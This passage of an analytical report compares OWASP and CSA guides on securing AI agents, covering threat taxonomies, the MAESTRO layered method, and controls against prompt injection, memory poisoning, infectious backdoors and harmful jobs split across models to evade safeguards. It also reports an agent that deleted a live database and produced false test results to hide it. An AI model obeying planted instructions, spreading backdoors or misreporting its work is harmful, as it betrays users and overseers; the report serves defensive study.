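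2. **Reactive.** The team logs every tool call and looks for signs of data leaving, or for chains of commands that get round its security policies. A search for salary files followed by an invitation to an unknown address should raise an alarm. OWASP also requires explicit user approval, but only for financial, medical or administrative functions. A team that applied this narrowly would let the invitation go out without asking.
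3. **Detective.** Most of these controls concern overload and supply chains. One suspends processes that use too many resources, and another monitors the agent's software components for signs of tampering. A single calendar invitation would probably pass both.

Playbook 3 gives a team several chances to catch the attack, but it doesn't include a list of permitted addresses like the one suggested earlier for the research agent. Such a list would block this invitation.

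The labels are also unreliable. OWASP calls logging reactive and automatic suspension detective, which is roughly the reverse of what the words mean. More seriously, Playbook 5, on human reviewers and manipulated users, repeats six controls from Playbook 1 almost word for word but omits the one that flags responses influencing people's decisions in unintended ways. That control is the most important one for T15. In one of OWASP's copilot examples, the attacker gets the copilot to replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and an employee then makes the payment. A team worried about that attack would have to look for the control in Playbook 1, which covers manipulation of the agent's reasoning.

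OWASP acknowledges that there is no cryptographic way yet to prove that a language model is intact, so its advice on rogue agents relies on controlled hosting, red teaming and monitoring. It also warns that a second check on an agent's outputs is limited by the same lack of capacity as human review. Other controls are hard to implement. For example, Playbook 2 requires "probabilistic truth-checking" of new memories against trusted sources, but OWASP doesn't name a tool for this or give an acceptable error rate.

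### Red teaming as a control

OWASP recommends red teaming for T7, T13 and T17. For T7, testers look for inconsistencies between an agent's outputs and the reasoning it should have followed. For T13, regular red teaming is one way to check that an agent is still intact. For T17, testers simulate supply chain attacks to find out whether the defences work. Only the T17 recommendation appears again in a playbook, as the final item in Playbook 3.

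OWASP gives no test procedure in any of these places. The closest it comes is a set of 66 attack scenarios that accompany the threats, most of them one or two sentences long. In one, an attacker manipulates a booking agent's function call so that it reserves 500 seats instead of one. This shows a tester what a successful attack looks like, but the tester still has to work out which inputs might cause it and how often to try them. Like the CSA guide, the document has no pass marks.

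OWASP supplies some practice material separately. OWASP (2025) stated in July that its code repository had a sample implementation of every threat in the taxonomy. These samples are deliberately vulnerable agents that show how an attack works. Version 1.1, released five months later, still describes them in one passage as work in progress. In December OWASP also offered FinBot, an application that security teams can practice attacking in a controlled environment, according to Security Boulevard's *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats* (2025).

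OWASP names three software companies that have also built tests around the T-numbers: Pensar, SplxAI and AI&ME. AI&ME's tool tests the whole application through its normal connection point, which is closer to what the CSA guide requires than sending prompts to a model alone. OWASP's article is poor evidence of how well the tools work, because it reports no test results and the three companies were helping OWASP with its developer events.

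### From version 1.0 to version 1.1

The original release, which OWASP dates to 17 February 2025, had fifteen threats, T1 to T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16 and T17. The *Threat Taxonomy* in a playbook for users of the MAESTRO method lists the original fifteen under nearly the same names, though it dates version 1.0 to April 2025.

T16 covers the protocols that agents use to communicate with tools and with each other. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a malicious agent joins an A2A exchange and exploits missing checks to approve a data deletion without the user's consent. In another, an attacker inserts false context into an MCP server's reply, and the agent trusts it because it arrived through the protocol. T16's name mentions several agents, but OWASP put it under the third question, on tools, so a team with one agent and one MCP tool will still find it.

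T17 covers harmful components that enter the agent through its suppliers. OWASP's first scenario is a real incident involving Amazon Q, a coding assistant. An attacker put an instruction to wipe the user's system into the assistant's public code repository, and Amazon unknowingly released it in an update. The instruction failed to execute as intended. In the second scenario, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation of test and live systems, among other things, but mentions no attacker and no tampered component, so the incident looks more like T7 than T17.

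Two older entries also contain newer material. T9 now includes the theft of an agent's persistent identity, meaning a formal account of its own on a company's systems. In OWASP's scenario, an attacker finds the agent's long-lived access token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it to reach the company's services directly, without having to fool the model or get past its guardrails. The access lasts until someone revokes the identity or replaces the token. Playbook 4 recommends short-lived credentials, which would also reduce the danger from the abandoned agent accounts that the CSA guide has no test for. This part of T9 was probably added late, because its extra title, "Agent Identity Compromise", appears only in the document's table of threats.

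T13 now includes "infectious backdoors". A compromised agent embeds malicious logic in its reasoning, and other agents that read its output adopt the logic and pass it on. In OWASP's scenario, the backdoor spreads through a financial system until the attacker has compromised transaction approval. The paper OWASP cites for this scenario dates from March 2025, a month after version 1.0.

OWASP left some of the older text in place. In the introduction to the threat model, it still says it has "not introduced a new threat or vulnerability" for supply chains, because its Top 10 for language-model applications already covers them, but it adds one, T17, five pages later. OWASP also announces five playbooks but provides six, and promises four example scenarios but provides three. The instructions for crediting the document name the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* instead, presumably because someone copied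 the licence page from there.

These slips are mostly harmless, but the supply chain passage could lead a reader to miss T17. The T-numbers can also cause confusion, because MAESTRO's playbook uses T16 to T47 for its own additional threats. It warns readers not to present those numbers as OWASP's. A report that cites "T16" should therefore name its source. The playbook also lists gaps in OWASP's original fifteen threats, including malicious software packages and tool descriptions that change after a user has approved the tool. OWASP's T17 and T16 now cover much of what was missing.

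OWASP does not appear to have revised the document in 2026. In September 2026, the vendor Fidelis Security still described the taxonomy as seventeen threats, T1 to T17. The unchanged date on OWASP's web page doesn't confirm this, because the date also stayed the same when OWASP released version 1.1.

Some of the document's cross-references are out of date. *Threats and Mitigations* refers throughout to the 2025 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, in which LLM03 is supply chain risk and LLM06 is "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more power to act than it should. ReversingLabs reports that excessive agency rose to third place in the 2026 edition and supply chain risk fell to fourth. Anyone who copies "LLM03" from *Threats and Mitigations* without the year will therefore point readers of the new edition to excessive agency instead of supply chain risk.

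### Whether the threats are specific to agents

Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* quotes a more basic objection to the original list, from an article on InfoQ, a news site for software developers. Most of the fifteen threats, according to the article, also affect other systems built on language models, such as chatbots, and OWASP had already documented them elsewhere. Alvas, who runs Entro Security, a company that sells protection for agents, makes a similar point in *3 Takeaways from the OWASP Agentic AI Security Research*, though not as a criticism. He thinks agents mostly make existing threats more complex.

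OWASP concedes part of this, describing its threats as "either new or agentic variations of existing threats". In version 1.1, it links nine of the original fifteen threats to entries in its Top 10 for language models and explains what an agent adds to each.

| Threat | Related language-model risk | What an agent adds, according to OWASP |
|---|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | Data and model poisoning | Attackers can corrupt a lasting memory while the agent is running |
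| T2 Tool misuse | Excessive agency | Agents remember earlier sessions and can delegate actions to other agents |
| T3 Privilege compromise | Excessive agency | Agents can delegate roles and inherit permissions as they work |
| T4 Resource overload | Unbounded consumption | Agents can start tasks and further processes without a person |
| T5 Cascading hallucinations | Misinformation | Agents can reinforce a false output through memory or self-criticism, or pass it on |
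| T6 Goal manipulation | Prompt injection | An injected goal can shift the agent's planning over a long period |
| T11 Code attacks | Prompt injection and unsafe handling of outputs | Attackers can use the agent's own functions and tools to execute commands |
| T12 Communication poisoning | Data and model poisoning | The target is passing messages instead of stored data |
| T13 Rogue agents | Excessive agency | A malicious agent can stay in a workflow unnoticed |

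Nine out of fifteen is a majority, but it supports InfoQ less than it seems to, because having a related entry in the table doesn't determine whether a threat is old or specific to agents. T12 and T13 are both in the table, and neither can happen to a chatbot that works alone. OWASP connects T15 with no earlier risk, yet an attacker could use an ordinary chatbot to show someone a phishing link.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a commercial site, by contrast counted eleven of the fifteen threats as entirely new and four as amplified. But its table lists an older language-model risk beside several of the threats it calls new, including T12 and T13. The two counts differ largely because nobody has agreed how much a threat must change to count as new. The comparison with chatbots is also somewhat unclear, because a chatbot with long-term memory and a few tools faces many of the threats OWASP describes.

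For a defender, it's more useful to ask whether the agent needs different controls. It does for T1, because cleaning the training data won't remove a false refund policy that an attacker planted in the agent's memory. Playbook 2 therefore recommends snapshots from which the team can restore an earlier state. The case for different controls is weaker for T11, since any application that runs code written by a model should do so in a sandbox. InfoQ's objection describes the list fairly but isn't a reason to ignore the list. Even the InfoQ article, as Briefly quotes it, acknowledges that tools open a new route for attackers, who can exploit any weakness in a tool once they control what the agent sends to it.

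Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scored sixteen security frameworks against 193 threats specific to multi-agent systems, deliberately leaving out threats to single models. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative came first with 65.3% coverage, and it also led in the design phase. This is also some evidence that OWASP did not mostly relabel chatbot problems, since a framework that did should have scored badly on this list.

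The result should be read with some caution. A generative AI model proposed the candidate threats, about 1,700 at first, and one certified professional did the initial review. The score is for the initiative, so it may reflect more than this document. Nguyen and colleagues used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the scale runs from 1 to 3, as seems likely, 65.3% corresponds to an average just below 2, and a framework that covered none of the threats would still score 33%.

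## OWASP's multi-agent guide: threat modelling in seven layers

Three of the seventeen threats in *Threats and Mitigations*, T12 to T14, concern systems with several agents. OWASP's separate *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (23 April 2025) applies the *Threats and Mitigations* list to real multi-agent systems.

The guide's threat-modelling method, MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), came from the CSA. Huang (2025) introduced it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the CSA's blog on 6 February 2025, about eleven weeks before OWASP's guide came out. Hacker Noob Tips' *Navigating the Labyrinth*, an unsigned summary of the OWASP guide, credits OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative with developing MAESTRO, but Huang's post is earlier.

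### The seven layers

MAESTRO divides an agentic system into seven layers, with the language model at the bottom and the agents' interactions with the outside world at the top. A team assigns each part of its system to a layer and asks what could go wrong there. The examples below come from the research system described earlier, in which one agent reads papers, a second checks facts and a third sends alerts.

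| Layer | What belongs there | Example component | One threat in this layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model itself | The model that reads the abstracts | A hidden trigger in the model changes its behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Stored data and the software that retrieves it | The notes database | An attacker alters the stored notes |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits developers use to build agents | The library that passes the model's requests to the tools | The library contains malicious code |
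| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers and cloud services the agents run on | The cloud server | An attacker tampers with the script that sets up the server |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | The log of sent emails | False monitoring data hides an incident |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply across all the other layers | The rule on which addresses the alerts agent may email | An attacker gets past an AI agent that watches for intruders |
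| 7. Agent ecosystem | The agents' dealings with people, tools and one another | Messages from the reading agent to the alerts agent | An outsider poses as one of the agents |

Huang lists 50 threats across the layers, with thirteen in layer 7, seven in layer 6 and six in each of the others. Some layer 7 threats fit his description of that layer as a marketplace, such as fake reviews that promote a malicious agent. But he also puts tool misuse, goal manipulation and untraceable actions there, and these can occur with a single agent that isn't part of a marketplace.

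The two organisations describe layer 6 differently. Huang's seven threats all concern AI agents that do security work, so a company without such agents would have no threats to list for this layer. In OWASP's guide, as Hacker Noob Tips summarises it, the layer covers access controls, policy enforcement and legal constraints. OWASP's description is easier to use because nearly every system has some of these.

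Oddly, Huang's 50 threats also omit prompt injection, the attack behind most of OWASP's copilot examples. He mentions it only later in his post, in a list of agent designs, as a danger for chatbots that accept almost any input. Layer 7 does include goal manipulation, which prompt injection can cause. The omission affects OWASP's guide less because the guide brings in the threats from *Threats and Mitigations*, where T6 explicitly covers prompt injection.

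### The procedure, applied to a trading system

OWASP's guide analyses three systems: an agent that handles expense claims, the ElizaOS agent framework, and MCP, the protocol that connects agents to tools. *Case Studies*, a page in the independent MAESTRO playbook, summarises the findings for each.

ElizaOS is the only one of the three that *Case Studies* describes as a multi-agent system. Its agents trade on blockchains, shared ledgers whose entries are practically impossible to reverse. Each agent has a wallet with private keys, and anyone who holds the keys can spend the money. Developers can extend the agents with plugins written by other people.

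Huang sets out six steps, which would apply to ElizaOS as follows.

1. The team breaks the system down into components and assigns them to layers. It also records what each agent can do, what its goals are and what it interacts with. The language model goes in layer 1, the plugins could go in layer 3, and the agents' trades with others belong in layer 7.
2. The team goes through the threats for each layer and adapts them to the system. "Compromised framework components" in layer 3 becomes a malicious plugin that steals an agent's credentials.
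3. The team looks for threats that cross layers. Here, a plugin can reach the wallet keys, so a bad plugin can lead to the loss of all the agent's money.
4. The team estimates the likelihood and impact of each threat and ranks the threats. Huang tells readers to use a risk matrix for this but doesn't provide one. A stolen key would rank high on impact because the owner can't reverse the payments.
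5. The team chooses mitigations for the highest-ranked threats. Some apply to one layer, some to several, and some are specific to AI, such as training a model to withstand hostile inputs.
6. The team puts the mitigations in place, watches for new threats and updates the model when the system changes.

*Case Studies* describes each threat in a sentence or two. With the layers and controls filled in as a team might reasonably choose them, the finished entry for the stolen keys could look like this:

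| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | T34, wallet key compromise |
| Route | A malicious plugin (T29) reads private keys stored where plugins can reach them |
| Layers | 3 for the plugin, 6 for the missing access control, 7 for the payments |
| Harm | The attacker empties the wallet, and the owner can't reverse the payments |
| Mitigation | Store the keys where no plugin can read them, and have the wallet itself enforce a spending limit |

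*Case Studies* recommends hard spending limits and automatic cut-offs for agents that handle money. These work well against T32, another of its threats, in which an agent gets stuck in a loop and pays a fee for every transaction it submits. But a limit in the agent's own software wouldn't stop a thief who has the keys, because the thief no longer needs the agent.

According to Hacker Noob Tips, OWASP's guide also examines how four features of agents make threats worse: unpredictable behaviour, autonomy, the management of agents' identities, and communication between agents. The stolen keys are an identity problem, and the looping agent is an autonomy problem. Unpredictable behaviour can cause harm even when no single agent is at fault, as in T38, where several ElizaOS agents respond independently to the same market signals and their combined trades crash a token's price.

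These examples show how to use the method but provide little evidence that it works, because *Case Studies* presents them as plausible scenarios, not real incidents. Only one example applies the method to a system of several cooperating agents, since *Case Studies* describes the expense system as a single agent and MCP is a protocol.

### What the layers reveal

Huang gives an example of an attack that crosses three layers. An attacker exploits a weakness in a container, the package in which a cloud service runs a piece of software (layer 4), to gain access to a running agent. The attacker then plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The next update trains the model on that data, which corrupts the model (layer 1). This last step works only if the team trains its model on its own stored data. A team that rents a model would avoid that step but would still have false data in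 its data store.

Someone using *Threats and Mitigations* would probably identify the poisoned store, because the guide lists memory poisoning as T1. They could easily miss the container, because OWASP left general software and infrastructure weaknesses to its other guides. The controls for T1 concern the contents of the memory, so the attacker could come back the same way after the team had cleaned the memory. OWASP gave MAESTRO's coverage of ordinary threats as a reason for not following it, but here that coverage reveals where the attack started.

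An attacker can also combine minor weaknesses. Hacker Noob Tips describes one who uses a flaw in the agent framework together with a weakness in the infrastructure to bypass the security controls. A team rating each flaw separately might consider neither urgent.

A flat list can include threats that spread, such as false outputs (T5) and backdoors (part of T13) that pass from one agent to another. But it only includes combinations that someone has already thought of. MAESTRO makes looking for combinations a step in the procedure, so a team may find one that is specific to its own system.

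That chance depends on the team. Seven layers make 21 possible pairs, not counting longer chains like the one that starts with the container. Huang names five general kinds of cross-layer threat, including supply chain attacks and data leakage, but gives no systematic way to decide which pairs to examine first.

### What the layers cost

MAESTRO takes more work to use than *Threats and Mitigations*. A team that follows Huang starts with 50 threats instead of seventeen, before it considers combinations, and many of the 50 overlap. Denial of service appears in four layers, whereas OWASP covers it with one entry, T4. Model theft appears in three layers. Huang lists data poisoning in layers 1 and 2, and describes it both times as tampering with training data.

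The overlap makes it hard to decide where some threats belong. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, sets its own rules for this. It puts a threat in layer 1 only if the threat depends on the language model's behaviour. If an attacker changes a tool's description, the threat can go in layer 7, 3 or 2, depending on what the change affects. *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* (2025), which applies MAESTRO to agents that use the web, simply places tool-calling protocols in layer 7.

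Even a simple component can fit more than one layer. *AAGATE* (2025), a design for a platform that governs agents, puts the server that runs the language model in layer 1 because it is the system's reasoning engine. But an attacker could also break into that server like any other machine in layer 4.

Uncertainty about which layer a threat belongs in is mostly a nuisance for a team working alone, because the threat is still in the model. It is a more serious problem when comparing two systems. If one team finds nine threats in layer 7 and another finds four, the difference may come from how each team assigns threats to layers.

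OWASP chose not to follow MAESTRO in *Threats and Mitigations* partly because it was worried about newcomers, and the extra work is consistent with that worry. In the same document, OWASP still advises practitioners choosing a method to note "the agentic extensions that MAESTRO brings".

The multi-agent guide's use of MAESTRO is consistent with this. *Threats and Mitigations* introduces readers to the dangers of agents, and a seven-layer method would distract from that. A team responsible for a system with many agents has more reason to accept the extra work. *Overview*, another page in the independent playbook, likewise describes MAESTRO as complementing OWASP's threat list, not replacing it.

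OWASP could have made the connection clearer. Version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations*, which came out more than seven months after the multi-agent guide, still explains why it doesn't use MAESTRO. That passage recommends MAESTRO but doesn't mention OWASP's guide to it.

### Two meanings of T16 and T17

T1 to T15 mean the same thing in both OWASP documents, but the numbers above T15 conflict. *Case Studies* attributes additional threats, numbered from T16, to the multi-agent guide, and two of those numbers also appear in version 1.1 of *Threats and Mitigations*.

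| Number | Multi-agent guide, April 2025 | *Threats and Mitigations* 1.1, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| T16 | Model inconsistency: the agent treats identical cases differently | Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse |
| T17 | Semantic drift: the agent applies old rules because its stored documents are out of date | Supply chain compromise |

The April numbers probably come from OWASP's guide, although the MAESTRO playbook claims them as its own. *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling*, an article by the consultancy Elevate, attributes the same names, up to T25, to the OWASP guide. OGWilliam Blog, another summary of the guide, lists "Model Instability" at T26, a number the playbook leaves empty, so the blog can't have taken that entry from the playbook. OWASP used two of the April numbers again in December.

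The conflict could cause a mistake. Suppose a consultant uses the April guide to examine the research system and finds that its agents still cite withdrawn papers because nobody has updated the search index. The company rebuilds the index, and the consultant marks T17 as fixed. A security manager who has only version 1.1 would wrongly conclude that the company had checked its models, libraries and tools for tampering.

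The same threat can also have different numbers. A malicious MCP server that poses as a genuine one is T47 in the April series, but in version 1.1 it would come under T16 or perhaps T17. Anyone citing a number above T15 should also give the threat's name and the document's version. If a report mentions only "T16", version 1.1 is the better guess, because OWASP calls *Threats and Mitigations* its "master agentic threat taxonomy". *Beyond the Mandate* labels its own threats T-1, T-2 and so on, which adds a little to the confusion.

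### Readers and later versions

Huang wrote his post for security engineers, AI researchers and developers. OWASP's guide suits a narrower group because it builds on *Threats and Mitigations* and is easiest to follow for readers who already know T1 to T15. Its users also need to understand the whole system, from the servers to the messages between agents. In a large company, that probably requires several people from different departments.

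The guide does not appear to have a second version. OWASP still listed it as version 1.0 in late 2026, although the same page advertised a second version of a different guide, on securing agentic applications. An update would be useful, at least to resolve the numbering.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, from February 2026, describes a tool called TITO ("Threat In and Threat Out"), which analyses an agent's code and sorts the threats it finds into MAESTRO's layers. Developers can run it every time they change the code, so the threat model stays up to date. A separate OWASP project, AIVSS, scores the severity of agents' weaknesses and has an appendix that links MAESTRO's layers to its own list of risks. A team could use those scores in step 4, for which Huang's post gives no matrix.

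TITO partly addresses a gap described in *ATAG* (2025), a paper on assessing threats to agents with attack graphs, which are diagrams of the routes an attacker could take. *ATAG* welcomes both MAESTRO and OWASP's threat list but finds no robust automated way to assess multi-agent applications already in use. A code scanner can't fully provide one, because threats such as the token crash depend on how agents behave together when they run.

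### Tests and criticism

Researchers have applied MAESTRO to other systems besides the payment protocol and the browsing agents. *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025) uses it for applications in which agents communicate through A2A, and *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) uses it for an agent that monitors computer networks. These papers show that people who didn't write the two organisations' guides can use the method, but they don't show that it finds more threats than a simpler list would. Testing that would require separate teams to model the same system with different methods, and no such trial appears to exist.

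*Securing Agentic AI* argues that STRIDE, PASTA and OWASP can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. But the OWASP document it criticises by name is the Top 10 for language-model applications, which OWASP didn't write specifically for agents. The argument is much weaker against *Threats and Mitigations*, which has entries for memory, planning and tools.

*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security company Bishop Fox, explains why STRIDE does not work well for agents. Each element in a STRIDE diagram is a process, a data store, a flow of data or an outside actor, but an agent can be all of these at once. Bishop Fox still expects teams to use both STRIDE and MAESTRO, which seems sensible, since STRIDE remains a good way to examine the ordinary software around an agent. In *Decoding Mastro*, an episode of their threat modelling podcast, Tarandach, Coles and Romeo discussed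 whether MAESTRO might be too complex for developers. OWASP had a similar worry about newcomers.

The most detailed criticism of the multi-agent guide is Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025), which proposed seventeen additional classes of threat. They judged that the guide did not cover ten of these at all and covered the other seven only in part. These counts don't measure the guide's overall coverage, because they chose the seventeen as examples of gaps.

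They overstate some of the gaps. They mark flawed evaluation as "Not Covered" because, they say, the framework doesn't treat benchmarks as something to attack, yet manipulated benchmarks are the first threat in Huang's layer 5. They also write that the guide treats hallucinations as isolated events, which is hard to reconcile with T5 or the guide's cross-layer examples.

Several of the other proposals involve no attacker. In one, a goal changes slightly each time one agent passes it to another, until the last agent does something nobody wanted. In another, a security filter rewrites a message between agents and removes an important detail, so a database returns the wrong records, or sensitive ones. OWASP could reasonably leave the first to quality testing, but the second belongs in a security guide because the defence itself can expose sensitive records.

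Their strongest example does have an attacker, who splits a harmful job between agents. A well-guarded model writes innocent-looking code, a model without safeguards supplies the dangerous part, and neither output looks alarming on its own. A team working through the layers could check every component and find that each behaved as its developers intended. The question in step 3, about how a weakness in one layer affects another, wouldn't obviously help either, since the well-guarded model has no weakness in the usual sense.

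Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point to ways of testing for such problems, though they ran no experiments themselves. One is NetSafe, a research framework in which testers plant false or harmful content in some agents and measure how far it spreads through differently connected networks. In the NetSafe experiments, networks that scored better on a measure of their structure also lost less performance under attack. A team could use such results to decide, before an attack, which agents should be able to communicate with each other.

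## OWASP's guides for builders and for testers

Once a team has a threat model, it still has to build the agent to withstand the attacks listed there and test whether it does. OWASP has a guide for each job. Its *Securing Agentic Applications Guide 1.0* (2025) is for people who build or defend agents, and its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) is for people who organise tests of generative AI in general.

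### Six components of an agent

OWASP dates the securing guide to 27 July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Launches Agentic AI Security Guidance* gives the publication date as 28 July and lists the intended readers as machine learning engineers, software developers and security professionals, including application security specialists.

*Threats and Mitigations* starts with threats and asks which of them apply to a system. The securing guide starts with the parts of an agent, which OWASP calls key components and numbers KC1 to KC6. SecurityCareers.help's *Securing the Autonomous Frontier*, a summary of the guide for heads of security, attaches these threats to each component:

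| Component | Where it is in the research agent | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| KC1 Language model | The model that reads the abstracts | T5 spreading hallucinations, T6 goal manipulation, T7 misaligned behaviour, T15 manipulation of people |
| KC2 Orchestration | The code that decides when to search, store and send | T6 goal manipulation, T8 untraceability, T9 impersonation, T10 overloaded reviewers, T13 rogue agents |
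| KC3 Reasoning and planning | The way the agent breaks "watch this field" into steps | T5 spreading hallucinations, T6 goal manipulation, T8 untraceability |
| KC4 Memory | The notes database | T1 memory poisoning, T3 privilege compromise, T5 spreading hallucinations |
| KC5 Tool integration | The software that connects the model to its search and email tools | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T11 code attacks |
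| KC6 Operational environment | The outside databases and the email service | T2 tool misuse, T3 privilege compromise, T4 resource overload, T11 code attacks |

This arrangement shows a danger that the six questions in *Threats and Mitigations* would miss. There, the question about memory selects only T1 and T5, and T3 comes up only for agents with tools. The securing guide also puts T3 under memory because of "context collapse", in which the boundaries between separate contexts break down and the agent reveals data to someone with no right to see it. If two rival laboratories shared the research agent, one laboratory's notes could appear in a summary written for the other, even without an attack on a tool.

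The guide distinguishes short-term memory, long-term memory, memory shared between agents and memory shared between users. The two laboratories have the last kind. Giving each laboratory its own database would remove that leak, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from planting false notes in either database.

KC6 has more subdivisions than any other component. It covers calls to outside services, running code, working with databases, using the web, controlling a computer and operating critical systems. Some of these are split into levels. At the "Extensive API Access" level (KC6.1.2), for example, a hijacked agent could make unwanted calls to other services with more authority than it needs. Early in a design, a team can check whether a lower level would be enough for the agent to do its job.

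The table in SecurityCareers.help's summary omits T12 and T14, which concern false messages and misplaced trust between agents. The summary doesn't claim to list every threat, so OWASP may well attach both to a component, most naturally orchestration. T16 and T17, on protocols and supply chains, are missing because OWASP added them to its taxonomy five months after the securing guide came out. A team using version 1.0 should add these two to its own list, probably under tools.

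### How the agents are arranged

The architecture patterns in the guide belong mostly to KC2. Elevate Consult's *Agentic Applications Under Attack* describes single agents that follow a linear path and systems of several specialised agents that share the work. Agents in a sequential system pass a task from one to the next, while those in a parallel system work at the same time.

Whether agents run in sequence or in parallel affects security as well as speed. In a sequential version of the three-agent research system, a false claim has to get past the fact-checker before anyone receives an alert. If the fact-checking and alerts agents run in parallel, the alert may go out before the check is finished.

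For systems with several agents, SecurityCareers.help recommends separating control messages, such as an order to send an alert, from data messages, such as a summary of a paper. Control messages need stronger checks on who sent them and whether anyone has altered them, so that an attacker who takes over the reading agent can't order the alerts agent to do anything. The attacker can still send it a false summary, so the system also needs some check on the data.

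### Advice for each stage

The guide's advice covers design through operation. At the design stage, the team models threats, decides what the agent may remember, and defines "safe failure" states. For the research agent, a safe failure could be sending no alert when the fact-checker is down.

In its advice on system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, the guide recommends listing what the agent must and must not do, marking where the user's text begins and ends, and telling the model to be wary of attempts to override its instructions. The model can ignore all of these, so they are much weaker than the deterministic controls the guide also calls for, which limit the agent to expected actions, systems and data sources even if an attacker has fooled the model.

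Checks on tool inputs also vary in how much protection they give. The guide recommends schemas, which are fixed formats that every tool call must match. A schema that only requires a valid email address would accept the attacker's address, so it would have to list the permitted addresses to block the attack. Developers who use schemas only to keep out malformed data will get less protection than they may expect.

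During building and deployment, developers scan their own source code for flaws and check outside libraries against known vulnerabilities. The library check wouldn't catch a new malicious change, such as the one in the Amazon Q incident. Developers also keep passwords and keys in a dedicated store instead of in the code, replace them regularly, and give the agent access to sensitive tools only for as long as it needs them. Agents that run code must do so in a sandbox with strict limits on file and network access. This is the only control that SecurityCareers.help calls mandatory, so a small team has to decide for itself how to prioritise the rest.

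Once the agent is live, the team monitors tool calls for unusual frequency or suspicious values. It also runs guardrails, which are filters that block or clean inputs and outputs. The guide favours placing these inside the application or the agent's own code, where they have access to the most context. For example, a filter on the company's mail server can detect that the research agent is sending an email, but a filter inside the agent can also check that the owner only asked for a summary.

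OWASP says developers should log an agent's plans, reasoning steps, tool calls and errors, but never passwords, access tokens or personal data. These requirements can conflict. A log entry for a single email could easily contain a name and an address, which the team has to remove while keeping a record of what the agent did. The last sub-test in the CSA guide's twelfth category checks whether logs meet both requirements, so it is a convenient way to test whether developers followed OWASP's advice.

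The guide also recommends an emergency switch that revokes the agent's access. To prove its identity to websites, an agent should sign its requests cryptographically, use published network addresses and appear in a public registry. These measures help a website tell a genuine agent from an impostor, but they don't protect against a genuine agent that an attacker has hijacked, because its signature would still be valid.

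### One poisoned memory

An attack on an agent's memory shows how far these controls go against a single threat. Suppose an attacker uploads a paper to a site the research agent reads. The abstract ends by claiming that subscribers share their notes on the topic with an outside archive, and it gives an email address. The agent saves the claim in its notes (T1). A week later, it treats the note as an established arrangement and prepares to send its notes to the archive.

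The guide's first controls for memory are access permissions and encryption. These would stop an outsider from opening the notes database, but in this attack the agent writes the false note itself, using permissions it needs for its job.

The guide next recommends validating anything written to memory. A check for commands might miss the claim because it is worded as a statement of fact. A filter for personal data might catch it by accident, since many such filters remove email addresses. But the research agent may need to remember some addresses, such as those of a paper's authors, and the team would then have to make exceptions.

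A person could also review new entries, which could work for an agent that saves five notes a day. With five hundred, the reviewer would probably start approving them unread, which is threat T10. An expiry date on entries would limit how long the planted note survives. But SecurityCareers.help recommends expiry for sensitive data, and the false claim doesn't look sensitive, so a team would have to apply expiry more widely.

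The most promising control changes how the agent uses what it has read. SecurityCareers.help cites Google's CaMeL as a design that separates planning from processing untrusted data. With this kind of design, the research agent would plan its steps from the owner's request alone. Text from a paper could go into a summary, but it couldn't add an email to the plan or choose who receives one. The false note could stay in the database for months without causing the agent to send the notes out.

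This works only if the developers treat the agent's own notes as untrusted, because those notes now include the attacker's claim. The design also makes the agent less useful for open-ended research, where the point is often to follow unexpected leads, because the agent can't change its plan in response to what it reads. And the false claim stays in the notes until someone removes it, so the team would still want the snapshots that *Threats and Mitigations* recommends for restoring an earlier state.

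### Testing in the securing guide

The securing guide treats red teaming and behavioural testing as separate kinds of assurance. According to SecurityCareers.help, red teamers should go beyond prompt injection and try to gain privileges through tools, poison the agent's memory and manipulate its plans. The guide names five frameworks to help with this: AgentDojo, Agentic Radar, AgentFence, Agent Security Bench and AgentPoison. AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench are also on the CSA guide's list of tools.

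Behavioural testing looks for unexpected actions, logical errors and harmful goals, whether or not there is an attacker. The team sets explicit objectives and picks a benchmark, such as AgentBench, HELM or WebArena. It then runs the agent in a controlled environment, and both people and software assess the results.

AgentBench and WebArena mainly measure how well agents complete tasks, and HELM compares language models on a broad range of measures. An agent could score well on WebArena and still obey planted instructions. The guide partly guards against relying on an unsuitable benchmark by advising teams to choose one that matches their security objective, such as confidentiality, and the threats they expect. A team worried about stolen notes would learn more from AgentDojo than from these three.

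A developer can learn from this what to have tested, but not how to test it. For the memory attack above, the guide names the threat and a tool that may help, but the procedure is in the CSA guide's sub-test 4.8.3.

OWASP's page for the securing guide shows only version 1.0, but in late 2026 OWASP advertised a second version of it on the page for the multi-agent guide. The component numbers may have changed in that version, so anyone citing a KC number should name the version, as with T16 and T17.

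### The four phases of the GenAI Red Teaming Guide

The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* is six months older than the securing guide and is meant for a much wider audience. OWASP lists its intended readers as security professionals, machine learning engineers, red teamers, risk managers, researchers who study attacks, security chiefs, architects and business leaders. It would be more useful than the securing guide to a manager deciding what to test this year and whom to hire for it, but less useful to an engineer building the research agent's memory.

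The guide divides testing into four phases. The examples in the table apply them to the research agent.

| Phase | What the team examines | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model evaluation | The model itself | How often does the model obey an instruction hidden in an abstract? |
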